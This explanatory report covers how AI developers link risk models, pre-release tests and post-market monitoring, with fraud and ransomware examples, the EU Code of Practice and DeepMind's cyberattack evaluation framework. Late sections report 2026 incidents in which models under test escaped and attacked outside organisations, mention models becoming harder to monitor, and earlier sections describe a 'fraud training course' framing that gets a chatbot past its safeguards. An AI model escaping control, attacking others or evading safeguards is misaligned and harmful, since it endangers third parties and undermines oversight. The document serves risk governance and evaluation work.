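# How risk modelling, pre-release testing and monitoring of deployed AI models inform one another

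## Risk models, tests and monitoring: how each should inform the others

Companies that build large AI models try to prevent serious harm in three ways. They reason about how a model could contribute to harm, test it before release, and monitor how people use it afterwards. In principle, these activities form a feedback loop. Companies should use their reasoning about harm to choose which tests to run, revise that reasoning in light of the results, and revise both the reasoning and the tests based on what they learn from monitoring.

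We can define the terms using a hypothetical chatbot that writes fluent business letters in dozens of languages. A criminal could use it to write fraudulent emails, such as one that seems to come from a supplier and asks a company's accounts clerk to pay the next invoice into a new bank account.

A *risk model* is a structured account of the steps by which a system could lead to harm, with or without numbers on the steps. Here, a criminal might open an account, get the chatbot to write the message despite its safeguards, get the message past the company's mail filter and convince the clerk to pay. A *risk scenario* is one such path from a source of danger to a harm. A useful risk model includes several scenarios, since the same chatbot could also keep up a romance scam for months or imitate a bank's security department. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos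 and colleagues, 2025) treats risk modelling as two coupled tasks, laying out the causal steps and then assigning them a likelihood and a severity. The result is a *risk estimate*, a statement in words or numbers of how likely and how severe the harm is.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or does under its safeguards. The developer of a chatbot might ask it for two hundred fraudulent emails and count the refusals, or send messages it wrote to volunteers and count how many volunteers fall for them. *Post-market monitoring* means gathering evidence about a model for as long as the developer offers it to users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts this evidence into three kinds: where and how customers have built the model into their products, what users do inside those products, and what harm results. For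 the chatbot, that could mean a list of the mail programs that include it, logs of suspicious requests, and fraud reports from banks.

### What can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be

The usual starting point for defining risk is a paper from the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

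R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the chatbot, the first lines of the set might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Scenario | Likelihood within a year | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A gang sends fake invoices to small firms | 80% | $250,000 |
| A gang impersonates the head of a large company | 4% | $5 million |
| Anything not on this list | ? | ? |

Multiplying likelihood by damage gives $200,000 for both of the first two lines. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying them because a single product hides the difference between frequent small losses and a rare large one. They preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence. A company that kept only the product could not see that the two scenarios may need different safeguards.

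The last line of the table also comes from Kaplan and Garrick. Critics of an early study of reactor accidents had complained that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a category called "other", to which the analyst must assign a probability as for any other scenario. The analyst always has some evidence about that probability, because no scenario in the category has happened yet; if one had, it would already have its own line. This makes monitoring part of the risk analysis for a product on the market. Each month without an unlisted scenario is weak evidence that the probability of "other" is low, and when one does occur, the analyst moves it onto the list.

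### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, by which they meant a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

A capability score measures something close to the ocean. Suppose expert reviewers judge 95 of the chatbot's 100 test emails convincing. That is a fact about the chatbot. How much money people lose depends also on how many criminals want to use it, whether the safeguards stop them, how good the mail filters are and whether the clerk has a rule about phoning the supplier. Touzet and colleagues put it in terms of inputs and outputs: a capability score goes into a risk model, and what should come out is a statement in units of harm and likelihood. They cite a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that makes the gap visible:

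P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The test of 100 emails informs only the first factor, which we can set to 1 because the chatbot can clearly write the emails. If the chance of misuse within a year is 50% and the chance that misuse leads to a loss is 10%, the scenario has a probability of 5%. If better mail filters cut the chance that misuse leads to a loss to 2%, the probability falls to 1%, even though the chatbot and its test score are unchanged. If the provider lets the chatbot send emails as well as write them, the risk may rise sharply while the writing score stays the same.

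The score also doesn't account for what criminals could do without the chatbot. They wrote fraudulent emails long before language models existed. The risk estimate should depend on *uplift*, which is how much having the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful step. A gang of fluent English speakers may gain almost nothing from a chatbot that scores 95, while a gang that previously could not write to English-speaking firms can now target them.

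A high capability score leaves most of the risk model still to fill in, but a low score can be strong evidence that a scenario would fail. If the chatbot cannot produce a coherent letter, the scenario fails at an early step and the other factors hardly matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on testing practice from an industry body of AI developers, describes tests that use this reasoning. Experts name a "bottleneck", a skill that attackers need and lack, and testers check whether the model supplies it. The inference holds only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*, so a low score from a weak test proves little. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have.

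### Four flows of information

**From scenario to test design.** In the order the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers first identify broad areas of risk, then work with specialists on detailed scenarios, and then build evaluations from those scenarios. In the email example, writing out the steps might show that the opening message is easy to write and that the fraud depends on the replies to a suspicious clerk's questions. The developer should then test whole exchanges rather than single emails.

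Without this flow, people test whatever is easy to measure. Touzet and colleagues see this pattern in published work on AI risk, where researchers choose what to quantify based more on the available measurements than on any ranking of scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of companies' safety policies, found a related fault in one developer's framework. The company chose which categories of danger to track and only afterwards wrote detailed threat models, which are risk models that include a deliberate adversary. The reviewers gave its risk modelling methodology 9% on their own scale and complained that the company showed little sign of having compared several risk models before choosing the categories. The framework does, however, require a plausible path to severe harm before a category qualifies.

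**From test result to risk estimate.** Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives the formal rule for this step, which is Bayes' theorem:

p(A given E) = p(A) × p(E given A) / p(E)

Here A is a claim and E is new evidence. Suppose A is the claim that the chatbot makes fraudulent emails markedly more successful, and analysts initially give it a probability of 30%. They then run a trial in which volunteers fall for chatbot-written messages more often than for messages written by human fraudsters. If such a result has an 80% chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the probability of the claim rises from 30% to about 63%. Few companies need to do this arithmetic for every test. It is more important to decide beforehand how each possible result would change the estimate.

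Reassuring results need the same care. In Kaplan's example, a hundred mice are given a dose and none falls ill. The experiment rules out a high rate of illness, but it cannot show which of the many possible low rates is the true one. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses a hundred requests for fraudulent emails in a row almost certainly does not comply with one in ten, but it might comply with one in a thousand or one in a million. If it received a million such requests a year, it would write about a thousand fraudulent emails at the first rate and about one at the second.

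Test results can also change the list of steps in a risk model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. Its example is a model's capacity to read very long documents. Analysts had worried about dangerous knowledge that a model acquires in training, but a model that can take in many papers during a conversation can also become dangerous through the material a user gives it. In the chatbot's case, a tester might paste in two years of a supplier's letters and get back a perfect imitation. The risk model would then need a new step, the theft of old correspondence.

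Test scores that aren't used to inform a risk estimate tend either to have no effect or to be treated as the estimate itself. A rise from 60 to 80 on a fraud benchmark looks alarming to one reader and trivial to another, and neither can say how it changes expected losses. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still have little guidance on how to use evaluation results in broader risk models. SaferAI, the organisation behind the work of Touzet and of Campos, has tried to fill this gap for cyberattacks with numerical models.

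**From observed use to the risk model.** Assumptions made before release go out of date, especially quickly in fraud, because fraudsters learn. Touzet and colleagues describe an analyst who treats phishing attempts (deceptive messages of this kind) as independent, like rolls of a die. But attackers can use what they learn from the first hundred failures in the next attempt, so the analyst underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds. Monitoring can also uncover a use that nobody had listed. For example, investigators might find that gangs hardly use the chatbot for writing and mainly ask it which employees of a firm are likely to approve payments.

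If these observations never reach the people who maintain the risk model, the company keeps defending an outdated estimate. More alarms alone do not fix this. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually updated risk estimates, points out that recent runtime monitors can detect that risk has passed a threshold but do not estimate where the risk comes from. An operator who knows only that suspicious requests have doubled can block accounts, but does not know which step of the scenario has become easier.

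Evidence from deployed models has its own bias. Ziosi and colleagues warn that databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports and may favour events that attract attention over those most likely or most severe. Email fraud is hard to attribute to AI, because the clerk who paid a false invoice usually doesn't know whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. An absence of reports should therefore lower the risk estimate less than it would for a product whose failures are obvious.

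**From observed use to new tests.** Suppose monitoring staff notice that criminals ask for "sample emails for a staff training course on fraud" and that the chatbot provides them. The staff close the accounts, and an analyst adds the trick to the risk model. Unless someone also turns the request into a test, the next version of the chatbot may comply too, and the developer will find out only after release. A test suite that never takes in cases from real use covers only what its designers imagined, so new models can pass it while users get around the safeguards in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum was still cautious about this approach in 2025, writing that observing earlier models in use "may also provide insights" into capabilities, risks and how well safeguards work.

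*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators recalibrate their alarm thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes to a system, and that they revise monitoring requirements when new signs of risk emerge.

### Precedents in safety engineering and medical devices

The risk-modelling methods come from safety engineering, especially nuclear power, where analysts trace accidents forward from a first failure and backward from a final one. Touzet and colleagues apply the forward method, the event tree, to this kind of danger. Their tree starts with the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes, then branches at yes-or-no questions: does someone adapt the model for attacks, do existing defences detect the new method, and does the attack reach critical infrastructure? Each route through the tree is a scenario, and tests or observations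 could supply a probability for each branch.

Medical devices offer the closest precedent for the other half. The international standard for managing their risks is ISO 14971, whose current edition the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2019 and confirmed in 2025 (ISO, 2019). Manufacturers keep a file for each device of the hazards they have identified, their risk estimates and their safeguards. Outsourced Pharma's *Closing The Loop On Risk Management With ISO 14971:2019* notes that the standard has always required manufacturers to use what they learn after production to revisit the risk process from the beginning.

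*Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, describes how a medical device manufacturer sets up a system for collecting information, gathers it actively instead of waiting for complaints, and reviews whether it bears on safety. The manufacturer must return to its risk management file if it finds a hazard that nobody had identified, an estimated risk that is no longer acceptable, benefits that no longer outweigh the remaining risk, or a change in the state of the art. It must then decide which risks to assess or reassess and consider new safeguards, which can extend to devices already sold. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) adds that manufacturers should check their pre-market assumptions against market data at defined intervals, with room for extra reviews in between.

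Peter (2022), in *Use of Production and Post-Production Information in Risk Management*, shows how the file changes. Peter, an investigator at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses three training scenarios:

- A maker of spinal implants finds a growing number of visibly contaminated devices, although its file lists contamination as a risk that a validated cleaning process has dealt with. The safeguard is weaker than the file claims.
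- A maker of patient monitors traces inaccurate readings to moisture inside the device. The file gains a new entry, the design changes, and the units already sold probably need action such as a recall.
- A maker of intravenous catheters learns from a public database that a catheter broke apart and seriously injured a patient. Its file had rated the harm from such a break as negligible.

The errors concern a safeguard, a missing scenario and a severity estimate, and evidence from outside the design process exposed each one. Peter quotes the standard's reason for requiring such evidence, which is that no modelling can replace "an actual medical device in the hands of actual users".

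The precedent applies only partly to AI models. A hospital usually knows which device failed and can return a broken catheter for inspection, whereas a chatbot's developer has to infer harm from logs and from the reports of people who may not know that the chatbot contributed. Developers also replace their models far more often than manufacturers redesign catheters, so each review has less time to take effect.

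### Two questions to put to any case

An organisation can have a risk model, a test suite and a monitoring team without any feedback between them. It can check for feedback by asking whether new evidence changed a test, an estimate or a decision, and how long the change took.

Both questions call for dated records more than descriptions of process. The catheter maker's file is enough to answer the first, because it shows the old rating next to what users experienced, but a policy of regular review is not enough to answer either. When new evidence agrees with the estimate, nothing may need to change, but the record should still show that someone compared the two.

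How much the delay matters depends on how quickly harm occurs and how often the company releases new models. If analysts notice a new kind of fraud in March and testers don't add it to the test suite until November, every model the company releases in those eight months goes out without a test for it.

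## The EU Code of Practice: the loop as a commitment to regulators

In the European Union, many of the largest AI developers have promised to keep dated records of this kind and show them to a regulator. The promise grew out of Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article leaves the method largely open. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out a method in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. It consists of ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. The European Commission, which had appointed the group as independent experts, published the chapter on 10 July 2025 as part of a wider Code of Practice.

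Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Signatories must always assess four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other systemic risks. Ordinary invoice fraud would probably not qualify, since criminals can commit it with much older models. A better example is a modestly skilled criminal group using a new model to break into a hospital's network, find the backups, encrypt everything and demand a ransom.

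Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign. The European Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company can use its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act, which takes less paperwork than other methods, but this evidence is not conclusive.

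The chapter applies to only some of these companies. It was written on the assumption that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, according to a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. The statement also warns that this number could grow. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and hundreds of models may pass that threshold within a few years.

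### From scenarios to estimates

A signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model. In doing so, it must consider what monitoring has revealed about this model and similar ones, and any serious incidents and near misses. Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Measure 2.2 then requires the signatory to develop scenarios for each risk, such as the attack on the hospital.

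Under Commitment 3, the analysis of each risk has five elements, which "may need to be implemented recursively" (as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*). Analysts may therefore have to return to one element because of a finding in another.

For the hospital scenario, the signatory would gather information that does not depend on any one model (Measure 3.1), perhaps police reports on how ransomware gangs get from the first infected laptop to the backups. It would evaluate the model (Measure 3.2) using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming or human uplift studies, and would have to include some open-ended testing to catch unexpected behaviour. It would then build a risk model from the scenario (Measure 3.3), taking into account everything it had learned from identifying and analysing the risk. It would use the same material, along with its records of serious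 incidents, to estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4).

These last two measures make two of the four information flows explicit duties. Signatories must include both test results and evidence from the model's use in their risk estimates. If a hospital's security team reports that the model helped a gang locate the backups, the signatory must consider that report when it next models and estimates the risk.

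That evidence comes from post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5). Under the definition Samwald and colleagues use, this monitoring runs from a model's market release to its retirement. Their examples include user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, searches of public forums and known malware, and logging that protects users' privacy. A signatory that runs its own products on the model must monitor the model inside those products. The monitoring has to show whether the risk might have become unacceptable and whether the signatory must update its Model Report. Signatories must also use best efforts to gather evidence for their forecasts of when a future model will reach a higher level of risk.

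The AI Act uses the same term for a different duty. Article 72, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, covers high-risk AI *systems*, such as finished products in regulated areas, and is meant to let providers check that these systems still meet the Act's requirements. Under the Code, providers monitor models to check whether an estimate of risk still holds.

Because the definition begins with market release, it excludes models used only by a company's own staff. Measure 1.2 covers part of this gap by requiring signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, including during development. They run these tests at trigger points they fix in advance, such as after a set amount of training or when more people gain access. They must combine the results with monitoring and incident reports and, depending on what they find, widen the assessment or repeat it in full. They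 must also complete a full assessment before release.

### Must the risk model shape the tests?

The only explicit link between testing and risk modelling in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues is in Measure 3.3, where test results inform the risk model. Measure 3.2 names one input to test design, the model-independent information from Measure 3.1. It also requires Signatories to choose methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", but it does not mention the scenarios or the risk model. The chapter's wording is therefore weaker than the common summary that risk modelling must inform the design of evaluations.

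Appendix 3, which governs how signatories carry out evaluations, does link scenarios to tests. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the misusers in the scenario could. If the hospital scenario involves a gang with rented servers and a collection of hacking tools, the testers must give the model tools at least as good and put as much effort into prompting it. They must also test the model in the way people are likely to use it, including with the kind of software that companies have already built around similar models.

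These rules specify how hard the testers must try, but not which task to set. A signatory could write a scenario that depends entirely on finding the backups, test the model on short hacking puzzles that contain no backups, equip it exactly as the gang would, and still satisfy the wording of the appendix.

The recursion clause provides a second link. If the risk model shows that finding the backups is the difficult step, a signatory should go back and test that step, although the clause's wording is "may need to", so the signatory judges when to do it. A company whose tests had nothing to do with its scenarios would still struggle to defend those tests, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and signatories accept that readers should interpret every measure in light of that purpose. The common summary is therefore a sensible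 interpretation of the chapter, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, would have to argue for it because no single sentence states it.

Drafts and official guidance are of limited help in settling this. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that it still lacks the clarity expected of the adopted version. It also had sixteen commitments for these providers, while the final chapter has ten, so its wording is a poor guide to the final text. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain which models and companies the obligations cover.

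The path from observed use to new tests is just as indirect. Model-independent information can include incident databases, so a publicly known attack on a hospital should influence the next evaluation. But Samwald and colleagues limit the term to information that isn't tied to a specific model, which seems to exclude what a signatory learns from its own product's logs. Appendix 3.3 helps in one kind of case, because it requires signatories to consider how far people have already got around their safeguards when testing them. A trick that defeats a filter should therefore lead to a test of that filter. A new harmful use that defeats no safeguard should first enter the list of risks and then a scenario, and from there it reaches the tests only through the weak links above.

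### Provisions that make a signatory look again

Before release, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Suppose the provider in the hospital example argues that the risk is acceptable because the model cannot find backups without expert guidance. It should then state that the argument fails if any tester gets the model to find them without such guidance. If a tester later does so, the provider's staff cannot easily dismiss the result, because the provider has already agreed in writing that it matters.

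Such an event is one of the grounds on which Samwald and colleagues require an update of the Model Report (Measure 7.6). Others are:

- a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies, for instance because it has gained new tools
- a material change in how people use it or what they build it into
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one
- a development that undermines the external validity of the tests, or a marked improvement in test methods

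If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. In all other cases, it must finish them within "a reasonable amount of time". The signatory must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

Since a company might overlook such grounds for an update, or prefer not to see them, signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt from this deadline if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe" to an older one. The exception for unchanged models weakens the loop most, because criminals can find new uses for a model that has stayed the same. A change in use still obliges the signatory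 to update its report, but only once the company has noticed it.

Signatories must reassess their whole Framework, the document describing how they manage risk, every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate (Measure 1.3). They must list each time they failed to follow it and explain why. Both the Framework and the Model Report need a changelog with the date of each change and the reason for it. Together with incident reports, a changelog would let an inspector see whether new evidence changed an assessment and how long the change took.

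Measure 4.1 makes the most direct use of a company's track record. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that reflects the uncertainty of their assessments, and Samwald and colleagues give "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. If a provider forecast that its models would need a year to learn to find backups, but they needed only five months, it should allow a wider margin next time. To do this, someone has to compare old forecasts with what happened. Historical accuracy is only an example, however, so a signatory could base its margin on other uncertainties.

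Under Measure 8.1, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring how the company handles them and giving independent assurance. Signatories are presumed to comply if they adopt an arrangement described in the chapter, in which the executive who oversees risk assessments must not also run research or product development. An executive trying to meet a launch date would then not also be in charge of judging the product's risks. This separation is optional, since a company may try to satisfy the measure in another way.

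Signatories must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3), and the AI Office can ask for more. A reader can use these to check whether the model was unable to do a task, refused to do it, or was stopped by a broken tool. Five samples are likely to miss less common faults. If a broken tool spoiled 20% of the runs, the chance that at least one sample shows it is about 67%, but if it spoiled 5%, the chance is about 23%.

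Independent evaluators also get access after release (Measure 3.5). Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, if any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access lets outsiders retest the company's assumptions when better methods become available.

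### Deadlines for serious incidents

Most of the fixed deadlines in the chapter are for informing the regulator. Measure 9.3 sets time limits for reporting serious incidents. These run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that it caused the harm.

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
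| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send further reports at least every four weeks, and a final one is due within 60 days of resolution. The root cause analysis, which analysts need most to correct a risk model, can wait until the final report, and the chapter sets no limit on how long an incident may remain unresolved. A signatory may thus have to report within two days that its model helped shut down a power grid, but it need only revise the assessment in which it judged the risk acceptable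 within a "reasonable" time.

The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. Signatories report data on a near miss when they can reasonably connect it to a serious incident. Otherwise, a near miss is an internal matter that may give the company reason to revise its Model Report or Framework.

### Where a signatory could comply only on paper

Much in the Code depends on what counts as "appropriate". Signatories develop an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail, conduct appropriate monitoring and apply an appropriate safety margin. One way to meet the standard is to follow "best practice", which the glossary defines as what the providers of these models accept as best. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* said not to expect performance indicators in the final version, and sharpened the reporting duties instead. There is a good case for that choice,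 because a rule that demanded, say, twelve scenarios for each risk would soon be out of date, and companies would write twelve whether or not they needed them. The drawback is that the AI Office must establish case by case what counts as too little.

Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they must justify to the AI Office. For the four risks that everyone must assess, the Code requires measurable "tiers" that the company defines in terms of the model's capabilities. The company may add risk estimates to the definition but doesn't have to. A release decision should rest on an estimate of harm, but the Code requires only that it "take into account" the risk analysis. A provider could therefore carefully estimate the probability and severity of an attack on a hospital, then decide on release mainly because the model scored below a threshold on a hacking test.

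The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". If the provider gives the hospital scenario that rating and two such attacks occur in the next six months, it can repeat the rating without contradicting itself, because it never committed to a frequency. An estimate of a 1 to 5% chance of any such attack in a year would be much harder to maintain. Vague estimates also undermine the safety margin, since nobody can measure how accurate "moderate" was. Words are reasonable where data are too scarce to support a precise number, but a provider could at least define in advance what range each word covers.

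A further gap is the exemption for a "similarly safe or safer model", which lets a signatory skip outside evaluation, the six-month update and publication. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than a reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must foresee no materially different scenario and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. This avoids unnecessary work for a minor variant of an older model. However, any model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption should rarely help a company with a new leading model, because that model will usually score higher than its predecessors.

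The public will see little of this. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2). They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Some details of a hacking evaluation should stay private because they could help attackers, but researchers cannot use a summary to check whether a finding changed a later risk estimate. The full report and its changelog go to the AI Office, so the value of the records depends on whether its staff have the time and skill to question them.

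The people who wrote the chapter had doubts about that from the beginning. In the statement that Future of Life Institute reproduces, they called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 that raises a related concern. Its signatories, who include civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

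### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these obligations until a year later. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these talks are still the first tool of choice. If they are not enough, the AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. For these evaluations, it can bring in independent experts and request the model's source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's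 blog.

The Code's first test came almost at once, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models being tested had attacked outside organisations. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that requests had already gone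 to more than 30 companies. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

One set of requests dealt with copyright and training data. The other, according to Mondaq, covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models on the market. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office therefore asked about monitoring within a month of gaining its powers. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

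The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but by 9 October it had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to the Swiss site cash.ch (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as the first test of the new rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents at all.

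In November the Commission requested more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Of these questions, the one about changes to risk assessment would show whether the feedback loop was working. The AI Office could check the companies' answers against the changelogs, if they had updated their Frameworks or Model Reports after the summer.

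Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the models were being tested when they broke out, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

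## Google DeepMind: choosing cyber tests from an analysis of real attacks

The EU Code never plainly requires a company to derive its tests from its risk models. Four months before the Code was published, Google DeepMind researchers described a way to do so for cyberattacks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). They objected that developers tested hacking ability mostly with puzzles and quizzes, and that it was unclear what a high score meant for the people who defend networks. If a model became good at taking programs apart to see how they work, for example, it would be unclear whether a hospital should buy different software, retrain its staff or do nothing.

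The researchers proposed looking at the time, money and skilled people an attack requires. A sophisticated attack takes enough of these to keep most criminals from attempting one. AI could change that by greatly reducing the resources needed for a demanding part of the attack. The most useful tests therefore cover the parts that take the most resources, and the researchers had to study how attacks unfold to find them.

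### From 12,000 attempts to 50 tests

Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Some of this evidence came from the Group's study of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Google's Gemini models. Monitoring one generation of models therefore helped Google decide how to test the next. But an attempt is weaker evidence than a successful attack, because it may have failed or gained the attacker very little.

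The researchers also consulted outside experts, public databases of major incidents and reports by security companies. They then chose seven typical attacks, or "attack chains", based on how common and damaging each was and how much attackers might gain from AI. The March 2025 text describes six of them: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic until it fails, intercepting communications, slipping commands to a database through a website, and exploiting software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. The researchers compare this collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Just as economists track the cost of the basket and replace items as shopping habits change, Google would track what the attacks cost to carry out as AI improves, and replace attacks as criminals change their methods.

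The researchers divided the attacks into stages using the Cyberattack Chain, a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They also sorted examples of recorded AI use by stage, combining delivery and exploitation.

| Stage | What the attacker does | An AI use on record |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | Researching an organisation's staff |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the harmful program or message | Creating fake company profiles |
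| Delivery and exploitation | Reaches the target and uses a weakness to get in | Writing more persuasive fraudulent emails |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Installing a mail plug-in unnoticed |
| Command and control | Directs the planted software from outside | Looking up network administration commands |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys data | Finding sensitive documents in large archives |

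For each stage of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues considered how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They called a stage where attackers face serious obstacles a *bottleneck*, and judged how far AI might remove those obstacles. In phishing, one bottleneck is gathering information about the victim. In a flooding attack, attackers struggle to generate enough traffic and hide its source.

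An example with invented figures shows why a stage's share of the cost matters. Suppose the ransomware attack on a hospital takes a gang 100 working days: 10 to learn about the hospital, 50 to build tools, 30 to stay hidden and 10 for everything else. If cᵢ is a stage's share of the cost and rᵢ is the fraction of that cost AI removes, the total saving is

S = Σ cᵢ × rᵢ

A model that halves the work of learning about the hospital saves the gang 5% of the attack's cost, while one that halves the work of building tools saves 25%. A developer who tested only the first skill could record rapid progress even though the attack had become hardly any cheaper. The researchers proposed combining such savings into a "cost differential score", possibly with more weight on common or critical attacks, but they did not publish a score for the model they tested.

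They then built 50 challenges with outside organisations. All were new, so a model could not have memorised the answers in training. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden string of characters. Some involved a single flaw in a single machine or program. Others required the model to work without alerting detection software, or to find its way through a simulated network. Eighteen of the challenges are variants of the other 32, which makes the set less varied.

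### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do in early 2025

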